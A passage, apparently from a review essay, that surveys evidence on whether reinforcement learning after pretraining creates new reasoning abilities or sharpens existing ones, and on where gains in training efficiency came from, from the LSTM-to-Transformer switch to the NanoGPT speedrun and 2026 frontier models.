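More training on that problem can't improve its pass@256, but it keeps concentrating the model's answers on the approaches it already uses most often. This makes the model less likely to try an unusual approach that another problem needs. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training data, the average score on two hard benchmarks rose from 37.3 to 37.7 with one attempt but fell from 75.2 to 70.6 with 256.

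Chen and colleagues then gave most of the weight to problems on which all or nearly all of the eight attempts had failed. GRPO provides no training signal when every attempt fails, but their version gives each wrong answer a negative reward, so the model becomes less likely to repeat it even when no attempt is correct. With 256 attempts per problem, the trained model matched or beat the base model on all four benchmarks, but its one-attempt accuracy was lower than GRPO's.

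The only large improvement was on AIME 2025, where the base model solved 16 of 30 problems (53.3%), GRPO 14 (46.7%) and the new method 19 (63.3%). On the other three benchmarks, the new method gained at most 0.4 points over the base. The experiments used one training set and models of about 7 billion parameters. A model that fails a problem 256 times may still be able to solve it. If its chance of success is 1 in 1,000 per attempt, it will fail all 256 attempts 77% of the time.

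*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) makes the stronger claim that ordinary RLVR can only exploit, preserve or lose what the base model's own answers already contain. This is nearly true by definition for a single update, since the model learns only from attempts it has made. It is less obviously true for thousands of successive updates, because each one changes which attempts the model is likely to make next.

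### Longer training and artificial tasks

People who think RL adds new abilities often cite ProRL, a 2025 experiment in very long training. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) reports ProRL's claim that enough RL lets a model solve some problems that its base model could not solve even with extensive sampling.

*Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a similar effort with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1. Prolonged training improved its results by 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in coding, 25.1% in science and engineering and 54.8% on logic puzzles. A small model can therefore keep improving for a long time, but the higher scores could also come from eliciting abilities it already had. Logic puzzle results may have improved most simply because the model had practiced those puzzles least.

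*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* reports a gain from longer training. When training seemed to have levelled off, the experimenters restarted it for 2,000 more steps, and accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8% even under lenient scoring. They describe this as a modest but genuine improvement in reasoning, on top of a much larger improvement in formatting.

It is hard to go further than this with ordinary language models, because nobody can search trillions of tokens of pretraining data for every trace of a skill. An apparently new ability may be an old one that the model rarely used. Abdulsalam and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing a small world and training a model from scratch only on data from that world.

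Their model learned rules for replacing strings of letters, such as shortening "ae" to "c" and "bc" to "a", always one rule at a time. In the RL stage, it had to reduce a long string to a single target letter within 256 tokens. The only reward was for reaching the right letter in the right format. On the harder problems, applying one rule at a time took too many tokens, so the model had to find shortcuts, such as turning "bae" straight into "a", which combines the two rules above. The pretraining data contained no such shortcuts.

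The pretrained model failed all 32 problems on the two hardest of five levels, with 1,024 attempts at each. After RL, it could reliably solve such problems within 16 attempts. The experimenters knew every rule, so they could check that the successful shortcuts were valid. The model first got better at single rules, and combined steps became more common than single ones only about halfway through training.

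Rejection fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate its own successful attempts, worked less well than RL. In a comparison run, the model improved faster at first but then levelled off, partly because successful attempts can contain invalid steps that happened to do no harm, and the model learns to copy those too. RL compares successes and failures on the same problem, so a bad step that appears mostly in failures becomes less likely.

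The central result also held in a real language model. After RL on simplifying logic circuits, Qwen3-4B could find solutions in 16 attempts that it had rarely found in 1,024 attempts before training. The shortcuts it learned also worked with new variables and on one kind of pattern that training had never required.

This is the best evidence so far that RL can build something new, but the new procedures consisted of steps the model already knew, and they depended on how pretraining had taught those steps. *Select and Improve* (2026) found a similar limit. The researchers taught some models to solve artificial problems only by reasoning forwards, some only backwards, and others by either method chosen at random. RL helped the models that knew one method apply it to longer problems, but they did not discover the other method, and their accuracy levelled off at about 60% for forward reasoning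 and 50% for backward reasoning. The models that knew both methods learned which one suited each problem.

### What next-token training learns too slowly

RL can also teach a model an ability that would take an impractical amount of data to learn through next-token training. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) shows this with parity, the question of whether a list of bits contains an odd or even number of ones. Parity is extremely hard for neural networks to answer in one step but easy to work out one bit at a time.

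Researchers trained a model on lists of 50 bits. A quarter of the examples showed the running calculation, and the rest gave only the answer. After about ten million examples, the model was still no more than 50% accurate when it always chose the most probable next token. A short period of RL then raised its accuracy to 100%.

The arithmetic explains the jump. The pretrained model imitates its data, so about 25% of its answers are long and almost always right, and 75% are short guesses that are right half the time. That gives 25 correct long answers and 37.5 correct short ones in every 100, so long answers make up 40% of the correct ones. If the model now trains only on its correct answers, the share of long ones, $p$, changes to

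$$p' = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

Repeating this raises the share of long examples from 25% to 40%, then 57%, then 73%. In the experiments, a model that always chooses the most probable token starts writing out the calculation once long examples exceed about a third. In this idealized version, one round is enough to pass that threshold. Tsilivis and colleagues prove for a simpler kind of model that the whole procedure is efficient as long as long examples do not become exponentially rare as the number of bits grows. They saw similar behavior when they fine-tuned Llama models on mixtures of long and short solutions to ordinary math problems.

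The pretrained model already wrote a correct calculation a quarter of the time, so by pass@k this is elicitation, even though RL took the model's normal answers from useless to perfect. The proof also assumes that the pretraining data contains some worked examples, which Tsilivis and colleagues think is a natural assumption about internet text.

### Reliability over long tasks

For most users, how often a model succeeds matters more than whether an ability is new. A success among 256 attempts is useful only if something can identify it. Tests can do this for code, but an agent moving a customer's records shouldn't make that many attempts.

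Long tasks also blur the distinction between adding an ability and bringing it out, because errors compound over many steps. A base model that gets each of 50 steps right 80% of the time will finish the task about once in 70,000 attempts. A researcher who gave it 1,024 attempts would almost certainly conclude that it couldn't do the task. If training raises the reliability of each step to 98%, the model will finish 36% of the time. By the usual test it has gained a new ability, even though it could already do each step.

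*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) calls this exponential decay a "multiplicative barrier" and argues that RL overcomes it by making existing skills more reliable. Practice on problems a model can already solve would then let it solve others that it couldn't before. If that is right, much of the disagreement over pass@k is about how many steps the test problems have.

A model that answers questions reliably one at a time may be less reliable when given several at once. In *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026) combined several unrelated questions that a model had answered correctly three times out of three into a single prompt. With ten hard science questions in a prompt, Claude Opus 5's accuracy fell by about seven percentage points. Across the models they tested, the drop was substantially larger than error rates on single questions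 would predict.

The open models whose reasoning could be measured reasoned less about each question when a prompt contained more questions. In the median case, each question in a prompt of ten would get about 29% of its usual reasoning. The models still got easy questions right but often got hard ones wrong. They had the abilities they needed but divided their reasoning badly among the questions, which pass@k on single problems would not reveal.

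### Practice for the test

A base model can look better than its predecessors because its developer prepared it for a particular kind of test. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this training on the test task in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. The developer uses knowledge of what the test involves to choose the training data, for instance by including plenty of multiple-choice exercises. They distinguish this from cheating because the developer does not train on the test's own questions.

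To correct for this, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tune all the models on the same task-related data before comparing them. On MMLU, newer models had scored higher than older ones with the same pretraining compute. After the shared fine-tuning, the researchers found that old and new models followed the same scaling law. Sudden jumps in ability at a certain size also largely vanished, because smaller models did well after the fine-tuning too.

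On MMLU, the apparent progress in pretraining recipes was mostly preparation for the test, and a little fine-tuning could give an old model the same benefit. This supports the value of refinement but also shows how easily a benchmark can exaggerate it. We can't tell from this result whether the newer models were better at things MMLU doesn't measure.

Hassid, Adi and Schwartz (2026), in *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning*, go much further, arguing that developers have returned to the methods of the BERT era, when each model trained on examples of the task it would face. To test this, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5 networks on about 100 billion tokens of worked solutions in either mathematics or programming. Before fine-tuning, some networks had Qwen's full pretraining of 18 trillion tokens, some had only 10 billion tokens of general text, and others had random parameters. The table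 gives one-attempt scores for the 14-billion-parameter networks.

| Pretraining | Fine-tuned? | MATH-500 | Competition mathematics | LiveCodeBench v5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | No | 56.5 | 4.3 | 8.8 |
| None | Yes | 79.2 | 29.0 | 51.0 |
| 10 billion tokens | Yes | 88.0 | 42.2 | 53.9 |
| Full | Yes | 92.5 | 44.8 | 60.3 |

A network without any pretraining solved half the programming problems after fine-tuning. It should have failed if fine-tuning only brought out what a model had learned in pretraining. Memorized answers are an unlikely explanation, since the makers of both datasets had removed questions that closely resembled the tests.

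But 100 billion tokens of worked solutions is itself a lot of training, and the network learned from it by predicting the next token, much as a base model does. The experiment shows that these tests require little general knowledge, but fine-tuning may work differently on a model that already has that knowledge, and the fully pretrained networks did learn faster. Hassid and colleagues acknowledge that mathematics and programming suit their approach, and they left out RL.

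Hassid and colleagues' more worrying result is that networks fine-tuned on mathematics did badly at programming, and vice versa, even with full pretraining. Commercial developers usually train on many subjects together, which may work better, but the researchers leave that question open.

Some individual scores look like the result of extreme practice for the test. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* mentions a version of Meta's Llama-3.2-1B with "Benchmaxx" in its name that scored 83% on BIG-Bench Hard and 48% on the hardest MATH problems. The next-best scores among models built on the same base were 36% and 8%. The paper does not investigate the reason, but it does check more widely whether models released after the AIME 2025 questions did better on them than their MATH-500 scores would predict. Across 90 models, the later ones had a small advantage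 that could easily be chance.

### The best scores at equal compute

Most of these experiments use small models and one or two kinds of task. *Prescriptive Scaling* is broader, using thousands of openly available models from 2022 to 2026. For each amount of pretraining compute, it estimates the score that only the top 2% of post-trained models exceed. It compares this boundary with the scores of official base models and checks whether the boundary moves as newer models come out.

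| Task | Boundary at $10^{24}$ FLOP | Gain over base models | Boundary over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (obeying format instructions) | 83% | large | some early rise |
| MATH level 5 (hardest competition problems) | 54% | large | kept rising |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied difficult tasks) | 70% | small | stable |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 56% | small | stable |
| MUSR (reasoning about stories) | 54% | small | stable |
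| GPQA (hard science questions) | 42% | small | stable |

Refinement raised scores a lot on two of the six tasks. On the other four, base models were already fairly close to the best post-trained scores. Refinement did little for BIG-Bench Hard and MUSR even though both test reasoning, which doesn't fit the usual summary that post-training improves reasoning and leaves knowledge alone. The large gains came on tasks where a model has to follow a set format or reach a mathematical answer that a program can check, and these are also the easiest skills to train with automatic rewards.

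The paper also looked at models released after the original leaderboard closed in March 2025, separating those built on base families already on the leaderboard from those built on new ones. The boundary fitted to the older models still held on nearly every task. The main exception was again MATH, where the boundary rose mostly for models with a lot of pretraining compute and hardly at all for those with little. Better methods for mathematics seem to have needed a strong base model.

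Between the earliest and latest models in the data, the estimated boundary for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on MATH and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. These increases reflect both better refinement and better pretraining, because a 2026 model of that size may have trained on far more text than a 2022 model. Large models largely lost their advantage on MATH but kept a clear one on MMLU-Pro.

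These comparisons cover only what people happened to try. Many of the models are community projects with modest budgets, and a company that spent heavily on an old base model might get past the boundary.

### Old bases with new recipes

In a more direct test, Hassid and colleagues used datasets from 2025 to train base models from 2024 whose pretraining had included no long reasoning. The 14-billion-parameter model's score on the programming test rose from 8.8 to 60.3.

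Their networks without pretraining can also be used to estimate how much each stage contributes. A network with neither pretraining nor fine-tuning would score about zero. Fine-tuning adds 51.0 points if counted first and 51.5 if counted after pretraining, so on average it accounts for 85% of the 60.3 points. On competition mathematics, the figure is 78%. Pretraining accounts for only 15% and 22%, despite using 180 times as many tokens. But these tests favor fine-tuning about as much as any could, and the calculation leaves out the compute needed for whatever stronger models wrote the solutions.

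*ParamΔ for Direct Weight Mixing* (2025) tries the opposite combination, an older recipe on a newer base, and needs no training at all. It subtracts the parameters of Meta's Llama 3 base from those of the finished Llama 3 Instruct, which leaves only the changes that post-training made. It then adds those changes to the newer Llama 3.1 base:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{base}}^{3.1} + \left(\theta_{\text{post}}^{3} - \theta_{\text{base}}^{3}\right)$$

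For the 70-billion-parameter models, the result reached about 95% of the average performance of Meta's own Llama 3.1 Instruct. The paper suggests that the missing 5% may reflect Meta's more thorough post-training of Llama 3.1.

The method probably works only when the two bases are closely related, because each parameter has to do roughly the same job in both. It therefore can't show what an old recipe would do for a base from a different family. The 95% figure also measures total performance, and the share of the improvement can be much smaller. If the original Llama 3 Instruct already scored 90% as well as its successor, applying its post-training to the new base would have captured only half of the gain between the two releases.

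## November 2025 to September 2026: did many small improvements matter, or a few large ones?

Sam Altman seems to have meant mostly recipe changes when he talked about multiplying 200 medium-sized things together. Such changes take effect only when a developer trains a new model. From November 2025, several researchers tested whether progress comes from many such changes by training small models with old and new methods. In the most detailed set of experiments, two large changes accounted for most of the gain in efficiency. Small changes mattered much more in a public competition to train a small model quickly, and probably in the improvement of training data. These results come from different scales and tests, so they conflict less than they seem to.

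### Removing one change at a time

Ho and colleagues estimated that better methods cut the compute needed to reach a given log-perplexity about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the inventions responsible. They trained a modern Transformer with only 3.6 million parameters, swapped one part at a time for an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

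| Older part | Newer part | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, a simple optimizer | AdamW | 1.87× |
| Normalizing values after each block of the network | Normalizing before it | 1.87× |
| Sinusoidal position encoding | Rotary encoding | 1.44× |
| GeLU activation function | SwiGLU | 1.17× |
| Layer normalization | RMSNorm, a simpler version | 1.09× |
| Earlier learning-rate schedules | Cosine decay | under 1.05× |

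The papers that introduced such methods had usually reported larger gains than later comparisons found. The gains also overlapped. Gundlach and colleagues built a "Retro" Transformer with old versions of four parts: the activation function, normalization, position encoding and learning-rate schedule. Multiplying the separate gains predicted that the modern version would be 3.43 times as efficient, but the measured figure was only 1.33. They attribute this to the parts of each design suiting one another, so that a modern network with one old part can do worse than one with all four old parts.

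The figure of 1.33 comes from lines fitted to many training runs, but comparing individual training curves gives 2.7. With either figure, these improvements to the Transformer fall far short of explaining a 22,000-fold gain.

### Two changes that grow with scale

The Transformer replaced the LSTM, an older network that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary. In a Transformer, each token can draw directly on all the earlier ones. Gundlach and colleagues found that an LSTM needed 6.28 times as much compute as the modern Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 26 times as much to reach a loss of 4.4, so the Transformer's advantage grew as the models got better.

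For each architecture, they fitted a curve to the part of the loss above an assumed floor of 1.9:

$$L - 1.9 = A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

The exponent $\alpha$ was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Setting the two losses equal shows that the efficiency gap grows with the Transformer's compute as

$$C^{\,0.093/0.067 \,-\, 1} \approx C^{\,0.39}$$

Each tenfold increase in compute thus widens the gap by a factor of about 2.4. The gap was 26 at roughly $3 \times 10^{16}$ FLOP. Extending the lines to $2 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, the paper's figure for the 2025 frontier, brings it to about 11,000. Gundlach and colleagues also included a twofold gain, taken from other papers, for mixture-of-experts models, in which each token uses only part of the network. This brought their total to 21,400.

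The other change whose benefit grew with scale was a correction to how developers divided compute between parameters and training tokens. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any extra compute into a larger model. In 2022, the paper behind DeepMind's Chinchilla model showed that data should grow about as fast as the model. By the formulas Gundlach and colleagues use, a developer with $2 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP would have trained a model with about 370 billion parameters on 90 billion tokens under the old rule, and one with about 20 billion parameters on 1.7 trillion tokens under the new rule. The new rule is nearly ten times as efficient at that scale, but the two perform similarly at the much smaller scales where Kaplan and colleagues ran their tests.

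The switch from LSTMs to Transformers accounts for a factor of 846 in the total 21,400-fold gain, and the Chinchilla correction for a factor of nearly 10. Gundlach and colleagues credit the two changes with 91% of the gain. That percentage is a share of the logarithm, which suits gains that multiply, so the remaining 9% is still a factor of about 2.7. Without those other changes, a $100 million training run would cost about $270 million.

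As Epoch AI points out, the Transformer experiments stopped at about $10^{18}$ FLOP and the LSTM experiments below $10^{17}$. The frontier figure therefore extrapolates to 200,000 times the compute of the largest run, and an LSTM would need about $4 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP to match a Transformer at that scale.

A small error in the slopes changes the estimate greatly over that distance. In the paper's sensitivity analysis, the central estimate for 2023 is 3,360, but making the difference between the two slopes 25% smaller or larger changes it to 485 or 35,860, even if the loss at $10^{16}$ FLOP stays as measured. The two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain in every case, so the ranking is much more reliable than the total. More careful tuning of LSTMs could also narrow the gap, and Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge finding very little earlier work on how to scale them.

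Their headline estimate for 2012 to 2023 is 6,930, and Ho and colleagues' 22,000 is about 3.2 times as large. They suggest the difference could come from better data, better tokenizers or a long tail of methods they did not test.

If an invention's advantage grows with scale, a developer can appear to improve its methods just by buying more chips. For example, if a company adopts mixture-of-experts once and then only makes its models bigger, its efficiency grows by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM but stays at twice that of an ordinary Transformer. Much of the steady yearly progress in older estimates could therefore be the delayed benefit of two changes made years earlier.

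### Old recipes on new datasets

Gundlach and colleagues held the training data fixed and measured loss, so their experiments could not detect gains from better data. Beren Millidge had argued that such gains explain most of what people call algorithmic progress. He noted that Alibaba's Qwen3 performs far better than Meta's Llama 2 despite having nearly the same architecture and training setup, and he credited a larger dataset that is much closer to the tasks people test. Epoch AI adds that Surge AI, which sells training data, had more than $1 billion in revenue.

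Millidge proposed training old and new recipes on old and new data with equal compute, and said he would bet heavily that the data mattered more. Researchers published a version of this experiment in September 2026. They took one public recipe and one public dataset for each of seven years, from GPT-2's recipe and OpenWebText in 2019 to OLMo 2's recipe and UltraFineWeb in 2025. They trained models on different pairings of recipe and dataset with up to $10^{19}$ FLOP, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions.

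At $10^{19}$ FLOP, switching from the oldest data to the newest helped as much as using 12.0 times the compute, and switching from the oldest recipe to the newest helped as much as using 3.7 times the compute. Millidge would have won his bet, at least at this scale. The two improvements also seemed largely independent, since adding separate effects for recipe and data explained 88% of the variation in scores.

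That independence doesn't carry over to compute. Multiplying 12.0 by 3.7 gives 44, but the researchers measured a combined gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. The overlap resembles the one Gundlach and colleagues found among architectural changes. Because of it, 12.0 and 3.7 are not the two factors' shares of a common total.

The largest of these runs used about a hundred-thousandth of the compute behind Olmo 3 32B, and the researchers give reasons why the balance might differ at the frontier. Poor text does more harm to a small model, which has little capacity, than to a large one. Strict filtering may also leave so little text that the developer of a large model has to repeat it many times. Many improvements help mainly by keeping very large runs stable or making them affordable, and those benefits don't appear in a small run. Although the researchers tuned the learning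 rate, they could not search every other setting, so they think their error bars understate the uncertainty about the recipes.

The results also depend on the choice of test. Models trained on the Pile, a collection of 22 sources including scientific papers, patents and code, did much worse than those trained on the older OpenWebText. The researchers suggest that most of this material helps little with English multiple-choice questions. At the largest scale, the NeoX recipe scored below the GPT-2 recipe but predicted held-out text better.

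The 12-fold gain from data should not count as one large improvement. OpenWebText consists of about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. To make a modern dataset, developers crawl much more of the web, then decide how to separate a page's text from its menus and advertisements, how similar two pages must be to count as duplicates, which languages to keep, and how strictly to remove spam. They may also train a classifier to predict which pages will improve a model, which requires choosing its examples and cutoff. Developers can test many of these decisions by training small models on both versions of the data. The experiment that found the 12-fold gain measured only the combined effect, so the gain may come from many small improvements contained in one dataset.

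### A race to train GPT-2

The best public record of small improvements building on one another is the NanoGPT speedrun. Contestants train a language model with 124 million parameters, about the size of the smallest GPT-2, until its loss on a fixed set of web text falls to 3.28. Everyone uses eight H100 chips, and the fastest time wins. Because contestants publish their code, each new record can build on the one before it.

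The starting time, in May 2024, was 45 minutes. By March 2026, thirty-six contributors had set 77 records and cut the time to about 86 seconds, a 31-fold speedup. The table shows six consecutive records from the middle of this period, taken from the history in *N-gram hinted language modeling* by Brunborg (2026).

| Main change | Seconds before | Seconds after | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster attention code and shorter documents | 168.7 | 163.9 | 1.029 |
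| Remove the first feed-forward layer | 163.9 | 163.0 | 1.006 |
| Adjust position encoding during training | 163.0 | 159.4 | 1.023 |
| Better coordination between chips, and other tweaks | 159.4 | 157.5 | 1.012 |
| Load data in the background | 157.5 | 153.9 | 1.023 |
| Mix each token's input with the previous one's | 153.9 | 152.8 | 1.007 |

The product is

$$1.029 \times 1.006 \times 1.023 \times 1.012 \times 1.023 \times 1.007 \approx 1.10$$

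so six changes, none of them worth as much as 3%, made training about 10% faster. A longer run of 25 consecutive records cut the time from 180.8 to 132.2 seconds, a factor of 1.37, with an average gain of only 1.3%. Contestants measured every change on top of the earlier ones, so these products don't double-count overlapping gains as the separate tests of Transformer parts did. They do leave out all the ideas that people tried without success.

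Smaller improvements produced most of the speed-up in this competition, according to a researcher who sorted the 77 records with an AI model's help. The researcher estimated that shallow and moderate ideas, including tuned settings, new versions of software libraries and adaptations of published methods, together gave a speed-up of about 21-fold, out of 31-fold overall. Deeper inventions account for the remaining factor of about 1.5. One of them was Muon, an optimizer that Moonshot later used for Kimi K2.

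In October 2026, a single idea cut the record from 39.9 seconds to 6.7. Brunborg gave the model looked-up hints based on n-grams, which are short runs of consecutive tokens. This sixfold gain was larger than all the improvements since the start of 2025 combined. The total speed-up from the original 45 minutes is now about 400-fold, and this record accounts for 30% of it on the logarithmic scale used for the LSTM comparison. A small network that only has to reach a loss of 3.28 may benefit from such hints much more than a large one would.

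*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (2026), by a member of Gundlach's team, analyzes the speedrun before Brunborg's record. It estimates that efficiency rose about 1.6-fold a year from 2019 to 2026, almost the same as the LSTM and Transformer experiments imply for models of that size. But for 2019 to 2023, the experiments predict a total gain of 2.85-fold, while the speedrun history implies 6.77-fold. The post suggests that contestants tuned their methods too closely to this one benchmark, but also that the experiments probably missed some useful inventions. If missed inventions explained the whole difference, they would have raised efficiency about 2.4-fold.

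The gains looked similar, though slightly smaller, when people applied the methods to models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. That lends some support to the view that small improvements add up, but leading models are far larger. Keller Jordan, who founded the speedrun, has said that some of the tricks probably won't scale.

### How much comes from faster software?

Some speedrun records reduce the arithmetic needed, and others get the same arithmetic done faster. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* gives rough savings for 16 changes from 2025. The ten machine-learning changes saved about 19 seconds, and the six engineering changes saved about 9. If engineering improvements are large, studies that count only FLOP miss an important part of progress.

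*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026, started an argument about the size of these improvements. Its author estimated that, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, improvements to the core learning method since 2018 probably total less than tenfold, or about 30% a year. The author allowed for a gain of up to 20-fold from system optimization, meaning better use of the chips, over a hasty early implementation. Even after many months of that work, a threefold gain might remain.

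A commenter replied that the figure for large training runs was about twofold. The evidence was utilization, the share of a chip's theoretical speed that a run achieves, which was 30% for Nvidia's Megatron-LM in 2019, 46% for PaLM in 2022, about 40% for Llama 3.1 in 2024 and 39% for Llama 4 in 2025. The FlashAttention optimization made attention about three times as fast, but attention is only part of the work in a training run.

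The two figures measure different things. Engineers may speed up a first rough version many times over if the company keeps the same chips and model, but if it buys more and faster chips every year, they have to solve new problems with communication between chips just to keep utilization at 40%. The post's author accepted the utilization data and described this work as running to stay in place. Utilization can't exceed 100%, so this kind of gain can't keep compounding.

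*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* supports the lower figure. It estimates that fewer FLOP explain all but about 1.1-fold of the speedrun's improvement up to early 2026. That remainder seems too low, because two upgrades of PyTorch, the software library that contestants use, gave gains of about 9% and 2.4%, which would account for all of it. The FLOP counts were also estimates by AI models. For 2019 to 2024, before the speedrun began, the post's rough estimate is a little over twofold, but errors in the inputs could mean that the true value is negligible or fairly large.

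The forum post also tries to account for a larger drop in cost. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training the full-size GPT-2 in 2019. In early 2026, Andrej Karpathy's nanochat project matched it on a group of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, a fall of about 600-fold. The author suggests this split:

$$6 \text{ (hardware)} \times 8 \text{ (data)} \times 5 \text{ (learning methods)} \times 2.5 \text{ (optimization)} = 600$$

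The last three numbers are guesses that the author chose to fit the total. They show that the account is possible without any factor being very large.

The same commenter objected that Gundlach and colleagues had tested six innovations when the field had produced more than 40, including new kinds of attention, ways of balancing mixture-of-experts models, and Muon, which the commenter credited with about a twofold gain. A coauthor replied that these came after the study's mid-2023 cutoff. That is a fair defense, but it also means the paper can't show whether the long tail has grown since.

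People inside the companies describe many small improvements alongside a few large ones. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a 2025 passage quoted in the post that leading developers regularly find ways to save compute, many worth about 1.2-fold, some about twofold, and a few about tenfold. He guessed that the total was about fourfold a year. Eight independent 1.2-fold gains would be enough, since $1.2^8 \approx 4.3$. The post's author suspects that Amodei counts some progress twice, for instance by crediting engineers with restoring utilization on new chips and also counting the chips as extra compute. Outsiders can't check because the companies don't publish lists of their improvements.

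### Yearly estimates, and what they leave out

Another approach is to estimate how quickly the compute needed for a given level of performance falls, without considering individual inventions. Anson Ho reviewed such estimates for Epoch AI and found that their error bars together ran from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. The table shows estimates from two papers he led, from Parker Whitfill and two colleagues, and from Aaron Scher.

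| Estimate | Gain per year | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | 3× | 2× to 40× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6× | 2× to 50× |
| Scher, 2025 | 20× | 2× to 200× |

The estimates depend on a limited number of models whose compute is often a guess. In an extreme case, GPT-5 matched xAI's Grok 4 about a month later with roughly a fifth of the compute. If that rate continued for a year, the gain would be $5^{12}$, or about 244 million-fold. The statistical models can also introduce errors. Ho's 2024 paper assumed that every developer had equally good methods at any given time, and Whitfill has argued that this could make its growth rate as much as nine times too high.

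Ho's best guess is that efficiency improves about tenfold a year with post-training included, and he gives an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and 50-fold. He finds the tenfold rate hard to reconcile with the models' designs. It implies that DeepSeek-V3 is about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, yet the two designs are not very different. He thinks better data and changes whose benefits depend on scale both help explain the gain, but he is not sure they account for all of it. Scale can't be the whole explanation, because models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute.

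These rates almost entirely leave out refinement. The 2024 paper excludes it, and the others have little data on post-training compute, although tuning and reasoning can raise the benchmark scores they use. Their results may therefore attribute an improvement from reinforcement learning to a better pretraining recipe. Ho found only one yearly figure for post-training, an informal estimate of threefold that Anthropic gave without explanation.

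### What pretraining experiments can say about refinement

Gundlach and colleagues say that their measure excludes instruction tuning and that reasoning models brought a large gain after the period they studied. Their finding that two changes account for 91% of the efficiency gain therefore doesn't show how much of a released model's improvement came from pretraining.

The data results are more relevant, because mid-training could give an old base model some of the same benefit. The 2026 experiment trained every model from scratch, so it didn't measure how much. To find out, researchers would have to take a model pretrained on the 2019 data, continue training it on the 2025 data, and compare it with one trained on the 2025 data throughout.

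The benefit of a refinement can also depend on the model's scale, as it did with chain of thought and DeepSeek's reinforcement learning. Ho suggests that human feedback and reasoning training would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model like GPT-2. An experiment on one small model could easily miss this dependence, as could a comparison of two releases that share a large base model.

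## 2026: base models improve again

Experiments on small models don't show how much the base models behind leading products have improved. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI published log-perplexity scores for its own base models from GPT-3.5 onward. By this measure, GPT-5.2's base model at the end of 2025 was hardly better than GPT-4's. Over the following year, OpenAI's base models improved more than they had between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The scores come from one company and one kind of text, and people disagree about how much of the progress in AI models should still be credited to refinement.

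### Larger training runs return

Google's Gemini 3 was an early sign, in November 2025, that big pretraining runs could still produce better models. OpenAI may have had to wait for hardware. To answer quickly, a model has to fit in the fast memory of a group of closely connected chips. *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* lists 0.6 to 1.4 terabytes of this memory for a server with eight of Nvidia's older chips, 6 to 8 for systems from Google and Amazon, and 14 to 20 for Nvidia's newer NVL72 racks. A hypothetical model with 3 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need 3 terabytes for the parameters alone. It would have to be split across several of the older servers, making it slower or more expensive to run. Nesov therefore expected OpenAI to keep the smaller GPT-5 as its flagship until it had enough of the new racks, in mid to late 2026.

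GPT-5.5 arrived in April 2026, and the press described its base as fully retrained. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* (2026), OpenAI doubled the price per token from GPT-5.4, to $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. The model used about 40% fewer tokens, so the cost of the same work rose by only about 20%. It scored 60 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, three points more than GPT-5.4. The higher token price is consistent with a larger model, though companies also change prices for other reasons.

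GPT-5.5 did about as well as GPT-5.4 on BullshitBench, which asks 100 questions that sound plausible but make no sense, such as how switching from tabs to spaces in a company's code will affect customer retention. Both models clearly pushed back on about 45% of the questions. Peter Gostev of Arena.ai, who reported the results, guessed that mid-training or post-training makes the difference on this test once a model is big enough.

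OpenAI called its next flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol, "a step function better than GPT-5.5" and charged the same price for it. OpenAI meant Sol to compete with Anthropic's Claude Mythos models. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches Claude Mythos rival GPT-5.6 Sol under government access* gives OpenAI's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work on a computer's command line. Sol scored 88.8% and Claude Mythos 5 scored 88.0%. Sol scored 91.9% in a new "ultra" mode, which hands parts of a task to several copies of the model working in parallel. That 3.1-point gain was larger than the 0.8-point gap between the two companies' models. Comparisons like this one reflect everything each company did to improve its model, so they can't establish which company had the better base model.

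OpenAI made the clearest statement about a large run in September, when it described GPT-6 Astra as its largest training run ever, on more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the model a "generational leap". Epoch AI had predicted a year earlier that GPT-6, unlike GPT-5, would probably take more training compute than GPT-4.5, and OpenAI's description suggests that it did.

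OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", without saying how much each contributed. The "largest training run" may include a lot of reinforcement learning, and for the first time OpenAI gave other models a significant role in supervising the training. The company updated the harness of Codex, its coding agent, at the same time. OpenAI reported that the new model and harness together finished 1.9 times as fast on a benchmark of web tasks as GPT-5.6 Sol had in the existing product.

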